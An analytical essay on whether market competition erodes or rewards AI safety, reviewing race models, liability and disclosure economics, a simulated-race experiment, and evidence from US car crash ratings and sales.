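Suppose consumers gain as much from a safe product as the firm earns, and an accident does $800 million of harm. The right liability is then $400 million, as in the example, so the firm is liable for half the harm. A single firm would wait, as society would want. Two rivals facing the same liability would still release early if a head start secures 90% of the market.

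Firms that build their products in similar ways are also more likely to release too early. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms expect to compete later and a head start is worth more. In the example, when the products' risks are unrelated, a firm will release early regardless of what it expects only if it would keep more than 94% of the market. That threshold falls to 83% when the risks are identical.

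Competition can also make firms release products too late, which lowers their own profits. Suppose the two products have identical risks and a 60% chance of being unsafe. An accident costs $100 million, testing catches 70% of unsafe products, and a firm that releases before its rival gets 60% of the market. If both firms release early, each can expect $10 million. But a firm that lets its rival go first learns from the rival's experience whether its own product is safe, and can expect $16 million. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and earn $4.7 million each.

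Choi and colleagues describe three regimes, assuming that L and δ are both 1 and that a product is more likely than not to be unsafe. If a head start secures 75% of the market, premature release can occur when the chance that a product is unsafe is below 60%. Between 60% and about 73%, too few firms may release early. Above about 73%, both firms wait, which also maximizes their combined profit. Whether a problem arises in the first two regimes depends on how accurate testing is and how similar the products are.

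A race to release is therefore most likely when firms have fairly good reasons to think their products are safe. That is reassuring only if they pay for much of the harm they cause, because liability deters them from releasing the riskier products. "Too few" also means too few for the firms' own profits. If an accident would greatly harm outsiders, society gains when firms hesitate to release.

The firms in this model can't invest in making their products safer, and they can withdraw an unsafe product after one accident. The assumption about withdrawal fits a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers but not an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. This complicates the paper's suggestion that governments could support open-weight AI to reduce first-mover advantages.

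### Racing for a prize with negative value

A firm can have a reason to race even if it expects the winner to be worse off than if nobody had raced. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

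A firm can expect to gain from developing AGI as long as the number of competing firms doesn't exceed a critical threshold. Above that threshold, it can expect to lose, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

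Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would earn its developer $50 billion if all went well, but had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that cost every firm $300 billion. The developer's expected loss would be $20 billion (80% of $50 billion minus 20% of $300 billion), while every other firm's would be $60 billion. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone were going to build it, each firm would rather build it first.

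*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race at an expected loss. It argues that well-designed private liability could still deter unsafe releases, because a developer can't be sure how bad a failure would be. The developer would never have to pay for an extinction, but the same fault could instead cause a survivable accident for which it would have to pay.

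In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money for AI firms speeds up AGI but doesn't always make it more dangerous. Extra resources for each firm lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number, and raise it when the number is above. A plausible reason is that a firm with something to gain from AGI also has a reason to survive its arrival. Dziuda therefore suggested that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Limits on computing power, a common proposal, could make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with few firms.

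A year earlier, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finding that recklessness can be greatest with two rivals and then decline as more join. In this model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player goes past some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. When all players are equally strong, the advantage from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five because a small increase in strength is less likely to change who wins when there are more players.

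In the 2026 model, more firms divide the same resources, while in Polborn's, an extra player only reduces the others' chance of winning the prize. AI probably falls between the two, since a new company brings new investors but also competes for the same chips and researchers. Neither result supports the idea that competition makes a dangerous technology safer than a single developer would, and in Polborn's model a single developer is more careful than two.

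Polborn also found that the other players match the level of restriction chosen by the player who cares most about winning, because more caution would make them lose the contest without lowering the risk. This result formalizes the worry that one careless developer can undo the care of the rest.

### Whether rivals can slow down together

If firms race because their rivals do, they might stop racing if their rivals stop. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too. A rival that no longer expects to lose the race next month can spend more of its budget on safety. The commitment has to be credible because a firm that only pretended to slow down would gain a lead over rivals that believed it.

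At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quoted this exchange and asked what enforcing a pause would require. In their model, two firms keep developing a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each advance by the leader brings some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, while existing technology adds no further risk.

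If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends by a predictable point, when a firm would no longer want to continue even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. But if firms learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, racing forever can become self-enforcing, which makes disaster certain.

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. In the model, if this suspicion is strong enough, two firms that are in fact rational always end in disaster. If it is weak, they very probably stop. Faster detection of a rival's decision usually helps, but not always, because it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

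A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down, pause and resume, as Amodei's September proposal would require. In the model, safety research advances at a constant rate, and there is no risk as long as the most advanced AI stays behind it. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast as AI would in that race. If the firms keep pace with safety research instead, their profits grow by 10% a year without risk. For the two firms together, racing forever is worth more than keeping pace only if the risk of disaster is below about 10% a year.

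However, firms don't always choose what is best for both. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing its behavior alone. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and keeping pace with safety is the only one when the risk is high. At risk levels in between, both are equilibria, so two firms can be stuck in a race that they would rather leave. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

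These firms count only their own lost profits, so restraint would be easier if they also cared about harm to others. Restraint is harder if they can hide what they have built, because a firm whose new capabilities become visible only at release can build a large lead before its rival responds. The paper therefore favors transparency about the models that companies use internally.

That recommendation seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the models differ. Their teams choose only once, so a team can use what it knows only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In the later models, firms can watch each other and respond, so one can slow down without giving its rival a lasting lead.

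### How much faster firms might race

Most of these models show the direction of an effect but not its size. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate the size for three companies during a "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on research spending that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

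Delay helps so much because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, each month of that research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8%. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

Gan separated two reasons for racing, the contest for commercial leadership and an externality, which is that each of the three companies bears only a third of the danger its speed adds. Their relative importance depends on which one the calculation removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

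These figures illustrate a scenario and don't measure the industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and used the model to calculate how strongly the contest must reward speed for companies to choose the assumed pace. The model can't reproduce that pace if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. The contest's large role therefore comes partly from the assumption that companies race very fast.

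The calculations are more useful for comparing policies. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. This result is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, though rivals slow down somewhat in both. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before.

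In the model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep much of their work secret.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Models rest on assumptions about how people respond to incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the online research platform Prolific and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

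In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 points if the opponent chose Safe and 2 if the opponent chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

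A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for a player who had chosen it less often.

Players chose Unsafe often, even when the maximum was 90%. This could have been sensible. If a race with this maximum lasts nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins, has only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. A player who chooses Unsafe in every round can expect only about 12. A player gains by being slightly less careful than the opponent, much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

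The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely if the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would influence their choices. Neither prediction came true. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns and found that players responded to their opponents. After a round in which a player chose Safe and the opponent chose Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high as after a round in which both chose Safe.

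They also concluded that falling behind encourages unsafe choices, but the evidence for this is mixed. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, a result that was barely statistically significant. After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

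The evidence that players copied each other is better but not conclusive. Some pairs may just have contained two reckless people. In an analysis that allowed for such differences between pairs, the figure of 1.8 fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The setbacks also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and the experiment had no customers who might have preferred the safer company. So the experiment somewhat supports the idea that people match a rival's risks, but it can't show how much AI company managers would sacrifice for speed.

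### If customers pay for safety

People who think competition rewards safety can reasonably object that these models treat safety as something a firm gives up in order to win. In Armstrong's model, teams subtract safety from their scores, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety and speed draw on the same budget. Gan leaves income from customers out of the companies' payoff. None of these models includes customers who prefer a safer product, although Daniela Amodei says her customers do prefer one, and in Tsoy's model a safer chatbot helps a firm sell more.

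*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI developers to invest considerably in safety against many types of accident, because much of that investment is hard to separate from improvements in product quality.

A small change to the first model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, shows how much this could matter. If customers reward precautions enough to offset half of the resulting reduction in a team's score, the score becomes c − s/2 and teams choose twice the safety level. With e and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero for two teams, and from 80% to 60% for five.

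Reputation has a similar effect in the model of Choi and colleagues. In the example where the early firm gets a 90% share, both firms release too soon because an accident would cost them only $400 million. If an accident would also cost a firm more than about $110 million in lost customers, both firms prefer to wait whatever the other does.

So in the models, competition erodes safety only when the reward for being first is larger than what a firm expects to lose through accidents, including lost customers. For the everyday faults of chatbots and agents, that expected loss could well be large enough to keep competition from eroding safety.

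The commercial incentive to be safe is much less likely to be strong enough when the risk is a rare catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies neglect the research needed to understand such risks, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can't easily see or punish this neglect.

Customers can even make the race more dangerous if they dislike a precaution, such as a misuse filter that blocks legitimate questions. If precautions like this lower a team's score by one and a half points instead of one, the two teams that had a 50% chance of disaster choose a safety level of one third, and the chance rises to 67%.

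## The case that the result depends on information, liability and timing

In the models above, rivalry helps or harms safety depending on what the modeler assumes about customers, liability and the value of a head start. Some researchers conclude that the effect of competition in any market depends on those same conditions. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out an early version of this view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI.

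Askell and colleagues start from the standard economics of product safety. If markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm a product could do, companies would invest as much in safety as society wants. They think that customers, courts, regulators and concern for reputation push AI companies in this direction, but more weakly than in other industries. Besides the harm to outsiders, they point out that buyers can't inspect a complex AI model any more than they can inspect aviation software, and that developers struggle to predict failures.

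Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. They also concede that being first in AI might be worth little, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and know more about what customers want and what regulators will require.

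Bengio and colleagues similarly write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". For example, the developer of an image generator may never have to compensate a person harmed by a fake sexual image made with it. It is unclear how well liability law can correct this, because model developers, application builders and users may all share responsibility, and outsiders often can't see how a developer managed the risk.

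### How much a delay costs

Allan Dafoe, introduced in an 80,000 Hours interview as Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, has suggested a way to think about timing. He describes competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a company's chance of winning rises when it invests more in winning and its rivals' investment stays the same. The slope is flat for a company so far ahead or behind that extra effort would change nothing, and it can be steep when rivals are nearly level.

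Suppose two AI companies are competing for a $200 million contract, and one is considering another month of testing. If the companies are evenly matched, the delay might lower its chance of winning by ten percentage points, an expected loss of $20 million. If it is far ahead, the delay might lower its chance by only one point, an expected loss of $2 million.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that position also matters in a model of rival states. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

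A critic of Dafoe's account argued that competition makes products too dangerous only when outsiders bear the harm. On this view, if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, they would have every reason to make it safe. Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse, but replied that companies can race too hard even when they risk only themselves. Each company's effort to win lowers its rivals' chances, so they put more into winning than is good for them as a group.

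Dafoe also pointed out that safety is hard to separate from performance, and suggested using "safety" to mean only the part that doesn't help a company win. On that definition, competition almost inevitably erodes safety. The disagreement is then about how large that part is.

### Why firms listen to the marginal buyer

In 1975, the economist Michael Spence analyzed a monopoly that chooses both the price and quality of its product. He found that the market can fail because prices carry no information about how much quality is worth to customers who would buy anyway.

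Let P(x, q) be the highest price at which the firm can sell x units of quality q. If the firm raises quality slightly, that price rises by P_q, which is what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer. The firm can charge all x buyers that much more, so it keeps improving the product until

x · P_q = the cost of a slight further improvement.

For a given number of buyers, society would want the firm to use the average buyer's valuation instead of the marginal buyer's.

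Suppose a chatbot has a million subscribers, and better privacy protection is worth $30 a year to the average subscriber but only $5 to those close to canceling. The firm can raise its price by $5 without losing them, which brings in $5 million. If the protection costs $10 million, the firm won't offer it, although its subscribers value it at $30 million. Conversely, if the subscribers closest to canceling care most about privacy, the firm may provide more of it than the average subscriber would pay for.

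AI companies have rivals, so their marginal buyers include people who might switch to another provider. A provider can partly solve the problem by selling a more private version at a higher price. But this doesn't work for safeguards against misuse, because a fraudster would choose the version without them. Regulators can't easily solve the problem either, since they would need to know the average buyer's valuation, which they can't infer from prices.

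### Why silence should expose unsafe firms

Buyers who want safety also have to recognize it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) argues that sellers will reveal their quality voluntarily if they can prove it cheaply. His example is a merchant who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples and who can't lie about the contents. If the merchant labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have said so. If the merchant leaves the label blank, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The argument doesn't require competition, because it applies even to a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

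Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains his reasoning, in which the best firm discloses first and the others follow in order of quality. Suppose four AI companies have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and a buyer will pay $1 for each point. If nobody publishes a score, buyers assume the average, 60, so the company with 90 publishes. Buyers then expect an average of 50 from the other three, so the company with 70 publishes too. The company with 50 follows, and buyers can then infer that the last company's score is 30. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

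Disclosure can stop early if it is expensive. If publishing a score costs $25 per buyer, the company with a score of 90 still publishes. But the company with 70 would be left with $45, so it stays silent and collects the $50 buyers will pay for an average product.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result. All of them are doubtful for AI.

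| Assumption | Problem in the AI market |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single, well-defined dimension | Safety includes privacy, reliability and resistance to misuse |
| Sellers know their own quality | Developers can't reliably predict how a model will behave after release |
| Disclosure is free | Testing costs money, and detailed results can help attackers |
| Sellers don't react strategically to each other | A few large providers watch each other closely |
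| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Some buyers dislike safeguards that block their requests |
| Buyers all want the same thing | A hospital and a game studio need different protections |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Buyers may not know which results are missing |
| Buyers know the range of quality on offer | Few safety figures are comparable across companies |

The developers' own ignorance is probably the most serious problem. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), the market must know that the seller has the information. Otherwise, a company with bad test results can pass for one that has no results. Forcing companies to publish everything could leave developers knowing even less. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

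Companies may also all benefit from not discussing the harms of their products. Dranove and Jin explain that cigarette makers were reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news could reduce demand for all cigarettes. An AI company with a relatively safe model could have the same worry.

Unraveling seems incomplete in AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on their commitments to share the results of safety evaluations. The scores ranged from 0% to Anthropic's 77%, with OpenAI at 64% and Google DeepMind at 43%. None committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. These scores measure written promises, though, and a company may publish more or less than it promised.

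Outside evaluators could make a company's statements easier to verify, but a review helps buyers only if they can see the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares disclosure options, from complete secrecy to detailed, continuing public reports. Secrecy may make developers more willing to host a review, but outsiders then can't judge its quality or conclusions, and developers face no public pressure to fix the problems found. A standard rating could help readers compare companies if the reviews covered similar topics.

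Grossman offered a warranty as a substitute when quality is too expensive to verify. A buyer can't easily check how well a car was built but can tell when it breaks down, so the manufacturer can promise to pay for breakdowns. An AI company could make a similar promise about specific failures. That would reassure customers, but it wouldn't compensate a stranger who is defrauded with the model's help.

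### A rule for deciding whether safety pays

A simple rule brings these conditions together. A firm that cares only about profit makes a safety investment if the following sum is positive:

gain from buyers who notice and switch + expected accident costs avoided − direct cost − profit lost to delay.

Here is an example with invented figures. An AI firm has an annual margin of $1 billion, meaning its revenue minus the cost of serving its customers. A safety investment would persuade 5% of buyers to switch to the firm if they could see the improvement, but only 20% of those buyers can. If these buyers add to the margin in proportion to their number, the firm gains

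$1 billion × 5% × 20% = $10 million.

The investment also lowers the chance of an accident that would do $2 billion of harm by two percentage points. The firm's liability share is 10%, so it avoids an expected cost of

$2 billion × 2% × 10% = $4 million.

The direct cost is $5 million and the delay costs $20 million in lost profit. The firm would lose $11 million by investing, so it doesn't invest.

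Changing a single condition can reverse that decision. If 80% of the interested buyers can see the improvement, the firm gains $19 million. If it is liable for all of the harm, it gains $25 million. If the investment causes no delay, it gains $9 million. With everything else unchanged, the firm breaks even when visibility reaches 42%, when its liability share reaches 37.5%, or when the cost of delay falls to $9 million. Smaller changes to all three conditions can also reverse the decision. With visibility at 30%, a liability share of 20% and a delay that costs $15 million, the firm gains $3 million.

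Society would probably want the investment even in the original case, because it prevents $40 million of expected harm for a direct cost of $5 million. The delay costs the firm $20 million, but much of that may go to a rival, and customers lose only the benefit of having the product sooner.

The example leaves out the threat of losing customers after an accident, which is what keeps sellers honest in Klein and Leffler's theory. An accident would have to destroy more than $550 million of the firm's future profit for that threat alone to make the investment worthwhile.

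The firm also has to estimate the risk correctly. If it believes the investment lowers the chance of an accident by half a percentage point instead of two, it expects to lose $5 million on the investment even under full liability. Askell and colleagues warned that overconfident AI companies might invest too little for this reason.

For the largest accidents, full liability is impossible because a firm can't pay more than it owns. If a firm with $50 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most 5% of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms take less care when they couldn't pay for all the damage.

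It also describes a model in which a firm's level of care depends on what it thinks is most likely to bankrupt it. A firm that mainly fears an accident may take more care than society would want, while one that mainly fears weak profits takes less care than its limited assets alone would lead us to expect. An unprofitable AI start-up would probably worry more about profits, so a price war could make it less careful even if its share of liability stayed the same.

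### What happens when the rival invests too

If a rival makes the same investment, buyers have no reason to switch, so the firm no longer gains customers by investing. But the rival also releases later, so neither firm loses customers because of the delay. In the original example, each firm then spends $5 million to avoid $4 million in accident costs, which leaves it $1 million worse off than if neither had invested.

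The table shows this for each version of the example. It assumes two equal firms, so any customers and profits one loses go to the other. The amounts are changes, in millions of dollars, from the case where neither firm invests.

| Condition | Firm invests alone | Both invest | Only the rival invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −11 | −1 | +10 |
| 80% visibility | +19 | −1 | −20 |
| Full liability | +25 | +35 | +10 |
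| No delay | +9 | −1 | −10 |

With 80% visibility, each firm does better by investing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore invest, and each ends up $1 million poorer, but each firm's investment prevents $40 million of expected harm. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about price wars, which hurt companies but mostly help their customers.

With the original figures, neither firm invests, and they have no commercial reason to jointly promise to do so. Raising the liability share to 20% gives them a reason, because each firm then gains $3 million if both invest. But each would gain $10 million if only its rival invested, so both are tempted to break the promise. Askell and colleagues call a situation like this a collective action problem.

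They argue that trust can help. A company should cooperate if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Here *p* is the chance that the rival cooperates. The company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does.

With a liability share of 20%, a is 3, b is −7, c is 10 and d is 0, so neither firm should invest even if it is certain its rival will. But if the faster firm had to spend heavily to win over its rival's customers, a head start might earn it only $5 million. It would still lose $10 million to the safer firm, so c would fall to −5. Each firm should then invest if it thinks its rival is more than about 47% likely to do so, and a credible promise or an outside inspection could be enough to make both invest.

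### How the other two views answer the rule

People who think competition rewards safety would say that the example underestimates the reward. If Zuckerberg is right about what customers will want from agents, far more than 5% of buyers would switch. If 25% would, the firm gains $29 million even at the original visibility. Visibility would also be higher on Daniela Amodei's argument, because businesses that use a model every day notice when it invents facts. And if safety work improves the product in other ways, those improvements would recover part of its direct cost.

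People who think rivalry erodes safety would say that the example underestimates the cost of delay. If a delay lowers a firm's chance of winning a $50 billion prize by one percentage point, the expected loss is $500 million. In the example, full visibility and full liability together would bring the firm only $90 million. Askell and colleagues accept this for extreme cases, writing that customers and courts might do little to encourage safety if a single advance could put one company years ahead of the others.

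Experts also disagree about how much companies fear an accident. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that market pressure will probably make firms release models even when they know that serious harm is likely. Another comment is that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. But the backlash would hit the whole industry, and a firm has no commercial reason to consider its rivals' losses when deciding how careful to be. One suggestion in the survey is that developers jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it.

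Supporters of the conditional view can explain almost any outcome afterward by choosing suitable values for the terms in the rule. They can test the view only by estimating those terms in advance or observing what happens when one of them changes. For example, the view predicts that firms will invest more in safety if buyers become able to observe it, even if liability and the cost of delay stay the same.

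## Whether buyers reward safety they can see: car crash ratings

If the conditional view is right, carmakers should have built safer cars once buyers could compare how well cars protect people in a crash. US crash ratings are a good test of this because each new rating began on a known date and researchers have detailed records of car sales and road deaths.

### How the ratings began

In 1972 Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US government's road safety agency, to give car buyers comparative safety information. A report that Congress requested from the National Academies in the 1990s describes what followed. NHTSA set up its New Car Assessment Program in 1978. The agency crashed selected 1979 models head-on with instrumented dummies inside, estimated the injuries people would have suffered, and published the results. After Congress asked in 1992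 for easier-to-understand information, NHTSA adopted a simpler rating scheme.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, began its own ratings in 1995. Euro NCAP, a similar European program, followed in 1997. In the first IIHS test, a car hit a barrier with 40% of its front, as in a crash between two cars that only partly overlap. IIHS rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives a "Top Safety Pick" award to models that do well across its tests.

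IIHS later added a side crash test in 2003, a roof strength test in 2009 and a harder frontal crash test in 2012 (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020, *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*). In the 2012 "small overlap" test, only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier, so the impact bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs it. Ratings also became harder to overlook, because a 2005 law required the government's results to appear on the label of every new car (Public Citizen, *Support for Consumer Information on Vehicle Crash Performance*).

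### The belief that safety doesn't sell

Before there were ratings, many people in the car industry thought that buyers didn't care about safety. Nash Motors put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. Ford then made safety a main theme of its advertising for 1956 models, but dropped it within months. In the early 1960s, Time's *The Belts Have Fastened* reported that Ford had to give up promoting belts because the public did not respond. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to a similar account in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* by The Henry Ford, the museum that holds the advertisement.

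The sales figures don't support that conclusion. In *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Ronan (1979) found that Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956. Its factory sales fell by 25.5%, slightly less than the industry's 26.6%.

Buyers also paid for the safety features that Ford offered as options. Crash padding went into 45% of its 1956 cars, and buyers ordered seat belts in 11% to 14%, depending on which of Ford's figures one uses. By comparison, 25% of buyers had ordered Ford's automatic transmission in its first year and 4% had ordered power steering. The seat belt orders overwhelmed suppliers, who had been making about 50 aircraft buckles a month when Ford began asking for 1,000 a day.

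Ford's managers decided in January 1956 to promote looks and performance instead of safety because Chevrolet had restyled its cars and was pulling ahead. Ronan also relays an allegation by the safety campaigner Ralph Nader that executives at General Motors (GM), Chevrolet's owner, pressed Ford to end the safety campaign because talk of crashes would put people off cars altogether. If Nader was right, GM had the same motive as the cigarette makers that avoided discussing the long-term harm of smoking.

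None of this proves that the campaign helped. Some Ford officials believed it had sold about 200,000 extra cars, but nobody knows how the company would have done with different advertising. Its market share had been even higher in 1954, at 30.9%. Ford's experience is weak evidence about whether safety sells, but the industry treated it as strong evidence that it doesn't.

The campaign did influence Ford's rivals. GM had said it would not offer seat belts, but by late 1955 it was selling them as an option. However, buyers couldn't tell a strong belt from a weak one. When the testing organization Consumers Union examined 39 brands of seat belt in 1956, two-thirds, including belts offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs, failed to meet minimum standards. Buckles broke and stitching tore. Competition had led carmakers to sell belts, but without a trusted test it gave them much less reason to make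 the belts strong.

### Whether ratings change what people buy

McCartt and Wells (2010), in *Consumer survey about vehicle choice*, interviewed 928 drivers for IIHS, and 86% called safety a very important consideration. Only quality and reliability ranked higher. More than three-quarters said they had seen safety ratings or similar information. But people who call safety important may still choose a car for its price or looks, so sales are better evidence of whether buyers reward safety.

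*Crash Test Dummies?* (Pruitt and Hoffer, 2004), an early study, found that neither carmakers' market shares nor their stock prices changed after the television program Dateline broadcast IIHS crash tests. The ratings were useful information that viewers ignored, since cars with better ratings also had fewer injury claims than others in their class. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the broadcasts presented the tests badly. Another is that the results mostly confirmed what people already believed about which cars were safe.

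IIHS reached a more encouraging conclusion by asking dealers. In August 2012 it announced that the Volvo S60 had done well in the new small overlap test. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports interviews with managers at 206 of the 314 Volvo dealerships in the United States. Dealers who gave figures had sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and 18% more Volvos overall.

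The next survey included a poorly rated car. In May 2013 the Subaru Forester earned a good rating and the Jeep Patriot a poor one, and television reports reached an estimated audience of 63 million. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales*, interviewed managers at 275 dealerships for each brand, and nearly all supplied sales figures. The table also shows the change in sales for each brand's other models, calculated from these figures.

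| Model | Sold in the week before | Sold in the week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester (good) | 1,243 | 1,422 | +14% |
| Other Subarus | 2,727 | 2,975 | +9% |
| Jeep Patriot (poor) | 426 | 419 | −2% |
| Other Jeeps | 1,888 | 1,906 | +1% |

The surveys in IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) can't support the institute president's confident claim that "safety sells." Dealers reported their own sales, the comparison covers only two weeks, and the second week included the start of a holiday weekend when many dealers hold sales. Sales of Subaru's other models rose by 9%, which could mean that the Forester's rating improved the whole brand's reputation or that Subaru dealers simply had a good weekend. IIHS also has an interest in finding that its ratings matter.

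The Jeep Patriot's poor crash rating appeared to have little effect. Only 38% of the Jeep managers knew about it, while 93% of the Subaru managers knew about the Forester's good rating. Just 5% of Jeep dealers had heard a customer express second thoughts because of the crash tests. Carmakers have more reason to publicize good results than poor ones, so buyers may reward the best cars without punishing the worst.

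*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) provides better evidence. A car that wins a safety award may also be well made in other ways, so its high sales don't show that the award caused them. Duong and Scott therefore used changes in the IIHS requirements for its Top Safety Pick award. For example, 2017 models could win the award with any headlights, but 2018 models needed headlights that were at least acceptable. A car with weak headlights and otherwise excellent results could lose its award without getting any worse.

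Duong and Scott applied this idea to more than 5 million new vehicles registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019. To isolate the effect of the award itself, they compared sales while holding a car's result on each of eight tests constant. They also controlled for lasting differences between models and for how well each brand was doing in each city and year. An award raised a model's sales by about 11%, which would increase a typical model's market share from 0.60% to 0.66%. A simpler comparison that didn't control for test results gave about 16%, so part of that apparent effect came from award winners being better cars.

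They then checked whether sales responded to requirements from earlier years, which should no longer have mattered. Sales did not respond meaningfully, which makes it more likely that the award caused the increase. Their standard error is compatible with anything from almost no effect to an increase of about 25%. Texas may also differ from other places.

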